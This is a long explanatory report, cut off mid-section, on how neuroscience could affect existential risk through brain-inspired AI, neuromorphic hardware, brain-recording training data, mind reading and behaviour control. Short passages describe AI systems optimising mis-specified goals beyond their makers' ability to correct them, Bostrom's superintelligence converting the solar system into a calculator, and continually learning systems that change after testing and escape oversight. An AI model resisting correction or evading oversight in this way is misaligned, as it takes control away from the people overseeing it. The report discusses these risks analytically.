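# How neuroscience could affect existential risk: routes through artificial intelligence, mind reading and behaviour control

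## What neuroscience can measure and change, and why that bears on existential risk

Neuroscience studies the brain and the rest of the nervous system, from single molecules to thought and behaviour. Most neuroscientists work on disease or on basic questions about how the brain works. A smaller literature is about whether their results could also change the odds of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, either by helping engineers build artificial intelligence or by giving some people new ways to read and steer other people's minds. Both arguments depend on what current instruments can detect and alter in a brain, which is much less than popular accounts suggest.

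### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry and process its signals. A neuron receives input through branching fibres called dendrites and sends output along a longer fibre called an axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences the next. A single neuron can make thousands or tens of thousands of these connections (Stanford University, *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*, 2026). Estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).

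When a neuron receives enough input, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down its axon. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which binds to receptors on the receiving cell and makes that cell more or less likely to fire. In recordings from patients, neurons typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at baseline, and some neurons in the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) reach 10 to 20 or more spikes a second during a task. Neurons also release slower, hormone-like signals that underlie states such as hunger and wakefulness.

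A brain learns by changing the connections between its neurons. These connections, called synapses, strengthen or weaken depending on which cells have fired and when, and neurons also grow new ones and prune others. Neuroscientists call these lasting changes plasticity. An engineer who wants to imitate how the brain learns needs to know the rules of plasticity. Copying a particular person's memories requires far more data, because it means recording the changes that plasticity has made in that person's brain.

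Neurons rarely act alone, and many of them duplicate one another's work. Stanford University compares a brain region to a choir of a thousand voices, whose music a listener can follow by hearing only ten. A decoder, a model that infers what a person perceives, intends or thinks from brain activity, can therefore work from a small sample of cells. A faithful copy of a brain would probably need many more. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the phrase "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the neurons.

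### What the tools resolve and what they can alter

No instrument shows everything in the brain at once. The main ones differ in how much detail they show, how much of the brain they cover, and whether they require surgery or can be used only after death.

| Tool | What it detects or acts on | Living subject? | Surgery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | Individual synapses | No | Not applicable |
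| Expansion microscopy (light) | Detail of about 20 nanometres, with labels for particular proteins | No | Not applicable |
| Implanted electrodes | Single spikes from a small number of neurons | Yes | Yes |
| Electroencephalography (EEG), from sensors on the scalp | Fast electrical activity, blurred over large areas | Yes | No |
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Slow changes in blood flow, averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons | Yes | No |
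| Magnetic stimulation | Large groups of neurons | Yes | No |
| Deep brain stimulation | Large groups of neurons around an implanted electrode | Yes | Yes |
| Focused ultrasound | Small regions, some of them deep in the brain | Yes | No |
| Drugs | Cells throughout the brain that carry the matching receptor or transporter | Yes | No |

Microscopes give the most detailed picture of the brain, but mapping even a tiny sample takes a lot of labour and data storage. For electron microscopy, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick and image each one. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its errors. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. The largest human sample mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery. It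 is 0.00007% of a brain, yet its data take up more than 1.4 petabytes, and the original release included only 104 fully checked cells out of about 16,000. In expansion microscopy, chemists instead swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses. This method also preserves molecular information that electron microscopy mostly misses.

Recording neurons as they fire requires a living brain and, in people, electrodes. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, surgeons inserted thin silicon probes into the brains of eight patients who were already undergoing neurosurgery. The probes recorded 596 neurons in total, at most about 100 at a time, in sessions of 10 to 20 minutes. Implants that stay in place can record for longer. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes spread over 64 flexible threads and sends its data out wirelessly. It is a brain-computer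 interface, a device that records from the brain, stimulates it, or both, and connects it to a machine. In mice, researchers can follow roughly a million neurons in the cortex using fluorescent markers, but that technique relies on genetic engineering and is not an option for people.

EEG and fMRI avoid surgery and cover the whole brain, but neither can resolve single neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues regard this trade-off between detail and coverage as fundamental, and think a complete neuron-by-neuron recording of a human brain will never be possible. That is a strong claim to make about future instruments, but the physical obstacles are real. They do not apply to dead tissue, which a microscope can scan for as long as funding lasts, so maps of the brain's wiring will probably advance faster than recordings of its activity.

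Tools that change the human brain are imprecise. Magnetic and deep brain stimulation affect whole populations of neurons at once. In animals, researchers can use optogenetics, which inserts genes that make chosen neurons respond to light, to switch those cells on or off. Ethical barriers and the difficulty of delivering the genes and the light rule this out for the living human brain at present. Imprecise tools can still have large effects. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, a common class of antidepressants, stop neurons from reabsorbing the neurotransmitter serotonin. Doctors prescribe them even though, according to Stanford University, neuroscientists have no clear explanation of why this helps with depression. Not knowing how an intervention works therefore offers little protection against people who want to use it.

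Stanford University calls most advances in the field incremental and places mind-reading implants closer to science fiction than to engineering. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the data rate of neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, and that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500, for the original map of a roundworm, to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. These accounts are compatible because instruments have improved quickly, while theories of what most circuits compute have advanced more slowly.

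### Existential risks, and what makes them more or less likely

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard early definition of an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the harm must be permanent, a world war or a decade of tyranny could kill or enslave millions without qualifying, so long as humanity could recover. A pandemic engineered to kill everyone would qualify.

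In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The forum post *What is existential security* lists three forms this could take: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse, or an inescapable dystopia. Ord described the third to the Los Angeles Review of Books as a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime has gained global power and holds people in extremely constrained lives. Neuroscience has a plausible connection with this kind of dystopia, though it is not an obvious cause of extinction. In 2002, Bostrom named mind-control technology as one way a world government might protect itself from revolt.

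Most of the links between neuroscience and catastrophe are indirect, and can be described as risk factors or security factors. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines a risk factor as something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as something that lowers it. Toby Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he guessed that making such a war impossible for a century would remove about a tenth of the total existential risk. He put that total at one in six, so the war factor would account for roughly one chance in sixty, more than many dangers that could destroy humanity directly. He suggested better education as a possible security factor.

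The button is useful because it allows direct and indirect dangers to be compared on one scale. The resulting numbers are still guesses, and they need not add up to the total risk, since removing one factor can shrink another. Ord also told 80,000 Hours that the concept is dangerous if used carelessly, because almost any worthy cause can pass for a security factor and people may use the label to justify what they already wanted to do. Brain research could be mislabelled in this way, so an argument that it affects existential risk has to name a mechanism and give some idea of the size of its effect.

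### Artificial general intelligence and the order of inventions

These mechanisms mostly work through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many researchers think AGI could cause a catastrophe, mainly because people might fail to control it. Engineers train an AI system to do well on some measure of success, which may not capture what they wanted. This mismatch is a nuisance in a weak system, but if a system plans and acts more capably than its makers, they might be unable to correct it. Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, that is told to solve a mathematical problem and converts the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

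An obedient AGI could be dangerous too, because a small group that controlled it might impose its values on everyone else. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) add the dangers of military use and of competition between companies that rewards the release of unsafe systems. They also stress that a wide range of outcomes remains possible, including very good ones.

If some technologies are dangerous and others protective, the order in which they arrive matters. Bostrom argued in 2002 that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail, but that people have some influence over how fast and in what order technologies develop. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For instance, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons.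 He called this differential technological development (also known as differential technology development). In a 2019 paper he restated the idea and included existential risk in the definition.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too soon, since public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to pursue. His larger objection is that the principle is hard to apply, because well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective. Bostrom's 2002 list of inventions worth hurrying included surveillance and also superintelligence, which he thought would help contain other threats. Nielsen suspects that few people would now defend including superintelligence. He gives brain-computer interfaces as another disputed case. Some people think they are obviously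 protective because they might amplify human thinking and help people keep pace with AI, while others think they are obviously dangerous because a company or government might use them to dominate individuals.

### Five routes from the laboratory to existential risk

That dispute is easier to settle by considering each of the five ways brain research could matter than by treating neuroscience as one technology. Each could change when AGI arrives, what kind of AI it is, or who holds power over whom.

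AI developers can copy principles from the brain. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition, drew on research into nervous systems. People learn a language from a small fraction of the text that AI models need, and Stanford University suggests that a better understanding of the mathematics behind this could improve AI. That understanding might bring AGI closer. It might also lead to brain-like AI, which uses learning algorithms taken from the brain, whatever hardware it runs on.

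*Recordings as training data.* Developers could also train AI directly on recordings of brain activity, without relying on principles of how the brain works. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) argues that text is only an output of the brain, and that recordings may contain traces of valuation and reasoning that text leaves out. The proposal is theoretical, and Donoso works for a neurotechnology company. If it worked, it could make AI more capable, closer to human values, or both.

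*Copying brains.* A whole brain emulation would be a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats emulation as a path to AGI with its own technical bottlenecks, so a slowdown in machine learning might not slow it equally. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect emulations soon, and thought that emulations, if they come at all, will probably come in the distant future, after AGI, or both. If they are right, work on emulation matters mainly for what it produces along the way, such as working models of parts of a brain.

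*Reading minds.* The remaining two routes act on people directly. A decoder that could expose lies or private thoughts would shift power towards whoever operated it. It might also let rivals verify each other's promises, so whether it would raise or lower existential risk depends on who has the device and who can refuse it.

Drugs and brain stimulation that alter mood, loyalty or aggression raise the same concern about state power as mind reading, but more strongly, because a regime that could remove people's wish to resist would have less need to detect it.

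A single piece of research can contribute to several of these at once. For example, after other researchers had mapped the connections of an adult fruit fly's brain, a team led by Philip Shiu used the map to model more than 127,000 neurons, with one adjustable number for the overall strength of a synapse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91% of the model's 164 experimental predictions were correct. Some tests used light to activate chosen neurons and check whether that was enough to trigger feeding or grooming. The work is a step towards copying a brain, and it is also a method for finding which cells to activate to produce a behaviour. Engineers can also study the map for efficient circuit designs.

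Speech decoding has a similar dual use. Researchers have reconstructed text from the brain activity of people imagining or attempting speech, and Donoso cites that work as evidence that recordings could enrich AI training. He adds that later discoveries may let researchers extract new signals from data they already hold. Researchers who record a patient today therefore cannot know every way the recording will be used.

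AI also speeds up neuroscience. It now traces neurons through stacks of microscope images and finds the patterns that decoders rely on, and respondents in *Futures with Digital Minds* thought it could hasten brain emulation. Some of the resulting neuroscience then contributes to AI. This makes differential technology development difficult in practice, because a grant to restore speech to paralysed patients also pays for methods of reading minds and, possibly, for data to train the next AI system.

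## Borrowing the brain's algorithms and hardware to build AI

Engineers began borrowing from brain research in the 1940s, before they had computers that could run the results. How much they gained matters for existential risk, because if neuroscience supplied AI's past breakthroughs, it might also supply the one that leads to AGI. Some methods began with an observation about nerve cells, but others came from psychology, mathematics or engineering, and researchers noticed the resemblance to the brain later. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) gives neuroscience more credit than this history supports, stating that the major leaps in AI share a common origin in the field. The paper grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) convened in August 2025.

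### From nerve cells to image recognition

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts modelled the neuron as a unit that outputs 1 if the number of active inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs and a threshold of 2, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are active, which is the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 1, it computes OR. If some inputs can also force the output to 0, networks of these units can compute any logical formula.

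The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt turned this model into a learning machine in the late 1950s. His perceptron gave each input an adjustable weight and changed the weights whenever it misclassified an example. Modern networks still consist of units that multiply their inputs by weights, add the results and pass the total through a simple function. The basic component of AI therefore came from the neuroscience of the 1940s. In the Simons Foundation's *Biological Brains Inspire a New Building Block for Artificial Neural Networks*, the neuroscientist Dmitri Chklovskii says the two fields "divorced" in the 1960s and 1970s, which left AI with an outdated picture of the neuron. His team has proposed a replacement based on current knowledge. Still, AI has made great progress with the outdated unit, so a component can be useful without being biologically accurate.

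AI image recognition borrowed an arrangement of cells from the visual cortex. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats while showing them bars and edges of light. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at one angle in one place. Others, called complex cells, responded to an edge at the same angle anywhere within a larger area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell pools the output of many simple cells. This would let the brain recognise a shape even when it moves a little.

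Kunihiko Fukushima turned that proposal into a computer model, the neocognitron, in 1980. He alternated layers of "S-cells", which detect a feature at one position, with layers of "C-cells", which tolerate small shifts, so that later layers could respond to larger, more complicated patterns. Yann LeCun and colleagues developed the idea into a convolutional network that read handwritten postal codes in 1989. Such a network slides one small detector across the whole image. A detector covering 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights, no matter how many positions the network applies it to. Using a separate detector at each of 1,000 positions would require 25,000 weights and far more training examples.

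Here the idea clearly passed from neuroscience to AI, but engineers added two essential parts. The first was the sharing of weights across an image, which is an engineering device because synapses in different places cannot simply copy one another's strengths. The second was backpropagation, which LeCun's team used to train the network. It uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to an error. Mathematicians and computer scientists developed this method, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything similar.

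### Replay in the hippocampus and in computers

People need the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to form new memories of events. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that fired together while it explored tended to fire together again when it slept. According to the theory that Zador and colleagues describe, the hippocampus stores single episodes quickly, the cortex learns general patterns slowly, and this replay during sleep gradually transfers memories from the hippocampus to the cortex so that new learning does not overwrite old knowledge.

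AI programs that learn by acting have a related difficulty. Successive frames of a video game are almost identical, and a network that trains on them in order adjusts too much to whatever has just happened. Experience replay avoids this by storing past moments and training the network on a random sample of them. The AI company DeepMind used the method in 2015 for its Deep Q-Network, which learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score, and which stored its latest million frames. Without replay, its score in Breakout fell from about 317 to about 10.

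DeepMind's team described experience replay as biologically inspired. However, the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced it in 1992, two years before the rat study, because it seemed wasteful to use each experience only once. Rats also often replay a route in sequence, whereas the Deep Q-Network draws unrelated moments at random, which is why the method helps. Neuroscience probably gave DeepMind's researchers, some of whom had trained as neuroscientists, a reason to take an old technique seriously, which is a smaller contribution to AI than inventing it.

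### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

The main idea of temporal-difference learning came to neuroscience from computer science. Richard Sutton set out the method in 1988, building on psychologists' models of how animals learn to expect a reward and on an early program that taught itself to play checkers. The method addresses the delay between actions and their results. For example, a player who loses a game after 40 moves needs to know which positions were bad, and waiting for the final result is a slow way to find out.

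The program instead keeps an estimate, V, of how much future reward each situation will bring. After every step it compares its old estimate with a slightly better-informed one:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation before the step, s′ is the situation after it, and r is any reward received during the step. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the program moves from a position it values at 0.50 to one it values at 0.80, without receiving a reward. The error δ is then 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.50, or 0.22. Because the error is positive, the estimate for the old position was too low, and the program raises it by a fraction of the error. If that fraction, called the learning rate, is 0.1, V(s) rises from 0.50 to 0.522. Over many games, information about wins and losses spreads backwards from the end of the game to the early moves.

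Meanwhile, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz was recording from the neurons in monkeys' brains that release the neurotransmitter dopamine. These neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, the neurons fired in response to the light and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate.

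Sutton's error term reproduces this pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and γ is set to 1 for simplicity, δ for unexpected juice is 1 + 0 − 0, or +1. After training, the light moves the animal from a situation worth 0 to one worth 1, so δ is +1 at the light. When the juice comes, δ is 1 + 0 − 1, or 0. If it does not come, δ is −1. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published this interpretation in 1997, nine years after Sutton's paper.

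A later idea also passed from AI to neuroscience. In 2017, AI researchers improved their programs by having them learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. Will Dabney and colleagues then looked for something similar in mice, and reported in 2020 that some dopamine neurons respond as if the expected reward were large and others as if it were small. Zador and colleagues acknowledge that dopamine signals also vary between brain regions more than a single error term would imply. The equation explains an important part of what these neurons do, but probably not all of it.

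### Whether attention came from the brain

Large language models run on transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, computes three lists of numbers for each word or piece of a word, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares each word's query with the other words' keys, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. In "the dog lost its ball", the value for "dog" might get most of the weight when the network processes "its".

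Zador and colleagues say this mechanism draws on the way the cortex gives more processing to relevant inputs, and they cite a 1985 study by Jeffrey Moran and Robert Desimone. In that experiment, monkeys looked at two objects within the area to which a single visual neuron responds. When a monkey attended to one object, the neuron's response to the other became much weaker. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the official report of the NSF workshop, where they call the transformer's version rather abstract, though akin to processes in the cortex. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) say only that it mirrors cortical mechanisms.

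The papers that introduced attention point to a different origin. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a translation program in 2014 because earlier programs squeezed a whole sentence into one list of numbers and lost information from long sentences. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published ten years later, Bahdanau traced the idea to school translation exercises, in which pupils look back and forth between two texts. He recalled that Bengio suggested the name "attention" near the end of the work. The Google team justified using attention alone mainly by its speed on parallel hardware and its ability to connect distant words.

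Attention in the brain and attention in a transformer also do different jobs. The brain has limited capacity, and attention lets it ignore most of what it senses. A standard transformer compares every word with every other, so a text of 1,000 words can need a million comparisons in each attention unit. Research on human vision had some influence on the transformer, because earlier AI programs had imitated the way people move their eyes around a scene. But the evidence that its attention mechanism came from a finding about neurons is weak, so the transformer, the largest recent advance in AI, is a poor example of what neuroscience can contribute.

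### How much later AI would have arrived

The historical record gives only a rough idea of how easily engineers could have replaced each borrowed idea. The artificial neuron would have been the hardest to replace. Statisticians already used weighted sums, so someone would probably have stacked them into layers eventually. But for decades few researchers expected such networks to work, and those who persisted often pointed to the brain as proof that simple connected parts could produce intelligence. Without that example, neural networks might have arrived a decade or more later, though this is a guess and no one has a good way to improve it.

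Convolution looks more replaceable. LeCun's network was working in 1989, but the approach took over image recognition only after 2012, when researchers trained a much larger version on 1.2 million labelled photographs using graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. For most of the intervening years, the field lacked enough data and computing power. In 2020, Google researchers showed that a transformer with almost no built-in knowledge of images could match the best convolutional networks if it first trained on about 300 million pictures. It did worse with only about a million. Convolution was therefore a useful shortcut while data were scarce. The 2012 result also brought money and talent into the whole field, which may have affected the date of AGI more.

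Without neuroscience, temporal-difference learning and attention would have been delayed only slightly, since neither depended on it. These cases suggest that the brain's most important contribution to AI came early, as evidence that networks of simple units can think. Engineers already have that evidence, so neuroscience's past contributions are a poor guide to how much its next discovery would help AI.

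### What neuroscience might still contribute

In their 2017 review *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Demis Hassabis and colleagues at DeepMind argued that brain research can help AI by suggesting new algorithms and by validating existing ones. If scientists find that the brain uses a method engineers already have, that method is more likely to be part of a complete intelligence and worth further investment. The dopamine findings are an example. Validation is useful when a research group must choose among many uncertain ideas, but less so when it can easily test them all on a computer.

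In *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI*, which first appeared in 2022, Anthony Zador and a different group of co-authors argued that the abilities people share with other animals may be the foundation for the rest, because perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and language over only a short time. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must behave as skilfully as its living counterpart.

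About seventy researchers and programme managers discussed similar ideas at the NSF workshop in Arlington, Virginia. Zador and colleagues used the discussions to list three weaknesses that they think larger models alone are unlikely to fix: AI handles the physical world badly, stops learning once its training ends, and uses too much energy and data. They propose a remedy from biology for each. Robots could have layered control like an animal's, with quick reflexes below and slower planning above. Networks could combine fast and slow memory systems, with signals that, like chemicals in the brain, determine when to learn.

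The proposal about memory is the most important of these for AGI. Zador and colleagues contrast a deployed model with a doctor, who improves with each patient. Developers can give a model documents to consult or let it read more text at once, but neither makes a lasting change to what it has learned, and further training can damage older knowledge. Animals avoid much of this damage. In 2017, DeepMind researchers drew on how synapses stabilise and made a network slower to change the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. This helped, but nine years later Zador and colleagues still consider continual learning unsolved.

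Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known argument against this programme. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision tried to build in their understanding of how people think, and that general methods that used growing computing power overtook them each time. This is a strong argument against copying the detailed layout of the cortex but a weaker one against copying a learning rule, since a rule can itself be a general method that improves with more computing power, as Sutton's own temporal-difference learning did. He also noted that modern vision systems had kept convolution but discarded most of what researchers once built in by hand.

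Recent progress favours Sutton's view. Zador and colleagues themselves write that frontier models are improving rapidly and solving open problems in mathematics, and that scaling may well continue to bring gains. The progress has come mainly from larger training runs, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and more computation at the time of answering, none of which required a new finding about the brain. Even robotics, the workshop's favourite example of a weakness, has advanced without much biology. Zador and colleagues report that learned controllers can walk over natural terrain and race drones at champion level. Workshop participants complain that the field has "not enough 'success stories'" or does not make them visible enough, according to the assessment of strengths and weaknesses that Fellous and colleagues append to the workshop report.

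The workshop's participants have an interest in more funding for their field, and AI companies have an interest in the methods they have already paid for. Critics say brain-inspired AI has had few successes. Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories replies that older work was too loose to test, because the brain is so complex that anyone could find support in it for a pet theory. He thinks new connectomes and recordings will let researchers discard bad ideas, and that truly brain-inspired algorithms are close. The data have improved greatly, but his prediction has not yet come true.

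Neuroscience's effect on existential risk through AI depends as much on how soon its discoveries are used as on how promising they are. The neocognitron came 18 years after Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper, and convolutional networks took another 32 years to dominate computer vision. If AGI is only a few years away, a discovery made now would have to be applied much faster to affect when it arrives. Neuroscience has more time to contribute if current AI methods stall, but in that case AGI would already be later than many people expect.

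AI could shorten the delay in applying biological insights to AI. Zador and colleagues say these insights go unused for years because nobody able to implement them understands their significance. A capable model can search both the neuroscience and AI literatures and test many designs, so this obstacle may be shrinking. New neuroscience will probably have little effect on when AGI arrives, but could have a large one if it solves continual learning or greatly reduces the data needed for training. It could have a larger effect on the kind of AI people build, depending partly on whether researchers understand the brain's learning algorithms before or after the circuits behind its motives.

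### Neuromorphic chips

Copying the brain's hardware is a separate project from copying its algorithms. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a frontier language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, while a human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. At that rate, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, around 1/14,000 of the energy used in the training run. The comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because one trained model can serve millions of people and the brain benefits from a long, resource-intensive evolutionary search. The gap is still large enough to make engineers look for its causes.

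AI uses more energy than the brain partly because an ordinary computer keeps its memory apart from its processor, and moving numbers between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic. In the brain, synapses both store information and take part in the computation. A standard transformer also multiplies large tables of numbers at every step, whatever the input, whereas only a small fraction of the brain's neurons fire at any moment.

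A neuromorphic chip is built to process signals the way neurons do, mainly to save energy. Intel's Loihi 2 places memory beside many small processing cores and represents activity as spikes. Its computing is event-driven, meaning that a core computes when a spike reaches it and otherwise stays almost idle. This suits a camera that sends data only from pixels whose brightness has changed, because a still scene leaves almost nothing to process.

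Neuromorphic chips can save a lot of energy on small tasks. In 2018 Peter Blouw and colleagues, whose company makes software for such chips, measured the energy several devices used to detect one spoken phrase. Intel's first Loihi chip used roughly a hundred times less energy per decision than a GPU, and about five times less than a low-power chip designed for neural networks. The comparison with the low-power chip is fairer, because the GPU handled one sound clip at a time, which wastes most of its capacity. A 2021 survey by Intel's Mike Davies and colleagues found energy savings of several orders of magnitude on some sparse, brain-like networks, but little or no benefit on conventional deep networks, the kind the AI industry uses.

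IBM's NorthPole chip, which the company described in 2023, keeps memory beside the processor but doesn't use spikes. Running a standard image-recognition network, it processed about 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a GPU made with comparable manufacturing technology. This suggests that engineers can get much of the benefit by placing memory close to the processor, without imitating how neurons signal.

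Memory capacity is the main obstacle to using these chips for large models. According to Fellous and colleagues, neuromorphic chips remain limited to small recognition tasks because they rely on SRAM, a fast memory that fits next to a processor but costs more than 20 times as much per bit as ordinary DRAM. Models with billions of weights do not fit, so IBM had to spread a language model of 3 billion weights, small by current standards, over 16 NorthPole cards. Moving the weights to DRAM would provide enough capacity but weaken the case for using spikes, because DRAM works best when it is read in a predictable order and spikes arrive unpredictably. Fellous and colleagues concede that updating a network layer by layer, as ordinary chips do, may remain the best compromise.

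Tobi Delbruck, a pioneer of neuromorphic sensors, wrote after the workshop that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" while ordinary digital chips kept improving. He now expects the useful part of the idea, skipping unnecessary computation, to spread through phones, wearable devices and robots. Jason Eshraghian, who designs neuromorphic systems, reports that such methods are already used in commercial products that run on ordinary processors. If they are right, the brain will influence hardware through a series of modest efficiency gains rather than a sudden replacement of GPUs by neuromorphic chips. According to the workshop's forecast, an AI supercomputer that uses less than a kilowatt is more than 20 years away.

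Governments have paid for much of this work. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ended in 2023, supported two neuromorphic systems, in Manchester and Heidelberg, and the US military's research agency funded an earlier IBM chip. China made brain-inspired computing one of the three parts of its national brain project, which began in 2021 with a budget of about 5 billion yuan. In August 2025, Zhejiang University announced a machine with 960 neuromorphic chips and more than 2 billion artificial neurons, running on about 2,000 watts. The number of neurons is a poor guide to what a machine can do, and none of these programmes has produced a competitor to the leading AI models. Fellous and colleagues nonetheless cite China's investment as a reason for the United States to spend more, so rivalry could sustain funding even without results.

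### Flourish and the search for a core algorithm

The largest recent private investment in brain-inspired AI went to Flourish, a company that the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams founded in 2025. Reardon had previously co-founded CTRL-labs, a neural-interface company that Meta bought. Wired reported in June 2026 that Flourish had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. The investors included Alphabet's venture arm and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, who contributed about a fifth of the money, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026).

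Flourish wants to find what its founders call the brain's "core algorithm" and use it to build AI that runs on 20 to 50 watts, about as much as a laptop. It plans to map real neurons with its own electron microscopes, concentrating on cortical columns, small vertical groups of cells that recur throughout the cortex. Some neuroscientists think each column performs a similar computation, in which case discovering that computation could explain much of how the cortex works. But Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup Trying To Copy* (2026) points out that there may be no single algorithm to find. A wiring map also does not show how synapse strengths change as an animal learns.

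The company's plan also depends on where the brain's efficiency comes from. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* reports that Flourish blames AI's inefficiency more on the structure of the models than on the chips, and hopes to improve existing hardware with better algorithms. Zador and colleagues blame both. If much of the brain's saving comes from keeping memory and computation in the same place, better software alone will not get AI down to 20 watts. Flourish is reportedly in talks with a chipmaker about a processor for its model, and such a chip would help if it suits the algorithm.

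SiliconANGLE says that the company expects a breakthrough within five years, while RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, which also relies on Wired, gives seven to ten years for a full analogue of the human brain. These may be separate milestones. In the shorter term, Flourish plans a model for consumer devices that keeps learning as people use it, with a memory system based on the hippocampus. RBC-Ukraine also repeats a claim that a fruit fly's network was ten times as efficient as a transformer, but does not say on what task or by what measure. When the round closed in June, Tech Times noted that Flourish had not shown a working system that matched its ambitions. The investment reflects what Reardon's backers believe and is only weak evidence that the algorithm exists.

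### Who could build powerful AI if computing became cheap

Zador and colleagues observe that AI's need for energy and data concentrates it in a few private organisations. Suppose brain-inspired methods cut the energy needed for a given task by a factor of 30, the gap that Flourish cites between a server GPU and a human brain. A group with 10 megawatts of power could then do work that now takes 300 megawatts, the scale of a frontier data centre. Many universities, mid-sized companies and small states could obtain 10 megawatts.

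The saving in money would be smaller if the group still had to buy the same number of chips. If electricity were a tenth of the cost of a training run, even free power would cut the total by only a tenth. An algorithm that needed fewer calculations or less data would also reduce the number of chips needed, and so spread the ability to train powerful models much further. The leading companies could use it too, and do 30 times as much as before with their 300 megawatts. They might therefore keep their lead while dangerous abilities became available to everyone behind them.

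If only running a model becomes cheap, a few developers still decide which models exist, although a stolen or openly released model could run almost anywhere. If training becomes cheap as well, governments lose one of their few practical means of oversight. Large data centres are easy to find and few companies make the chips inside them, but a system that learned on a laptop's worth of power would be far harder to detect. It could also change after its developer had tested it, and Zador and colleagues warn that continual learning creates new problems for certification and regulation.

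Wider access would also reduce the danger that one company or government gains lasting control through AI. Chiara Bartolozzi, a robotics researcher at the NSF workshop, hopes that brain-like efficiency will make AI affordable to independent researchers and therefore more democratic. Wider access helps most if the main threat is a monopoly of power. But if a single user could cause a catastrophe, for example by designing a pathogen, every additional group with an unrestricted model adds to the risk.

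## Using brain recordings to train AI

Engineers can copy an algorithm from the brain only after someone has worked out what it is. Training AI directly on brain recordings could skip that step, because a network can learn patterns in brain activity that no scientist has explained. Researchers have already improved small vision and speech models this way. Some hope the method will also make AI safer, because a system that represents the world as people do might make fewer bizarre mistakes and be more likely to interpret instructions as intended.

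### Fitting an encoding model

Much of this work relies on an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from what a person sees, hears or reads, while a decoder does the reverse. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) used public fMRI recordings of eight people, who each listened to 27 podcast stories totalling 6.4 hours. The scanner produced an image about every two seconds, and each image divides the brain into small cubes called voxels.

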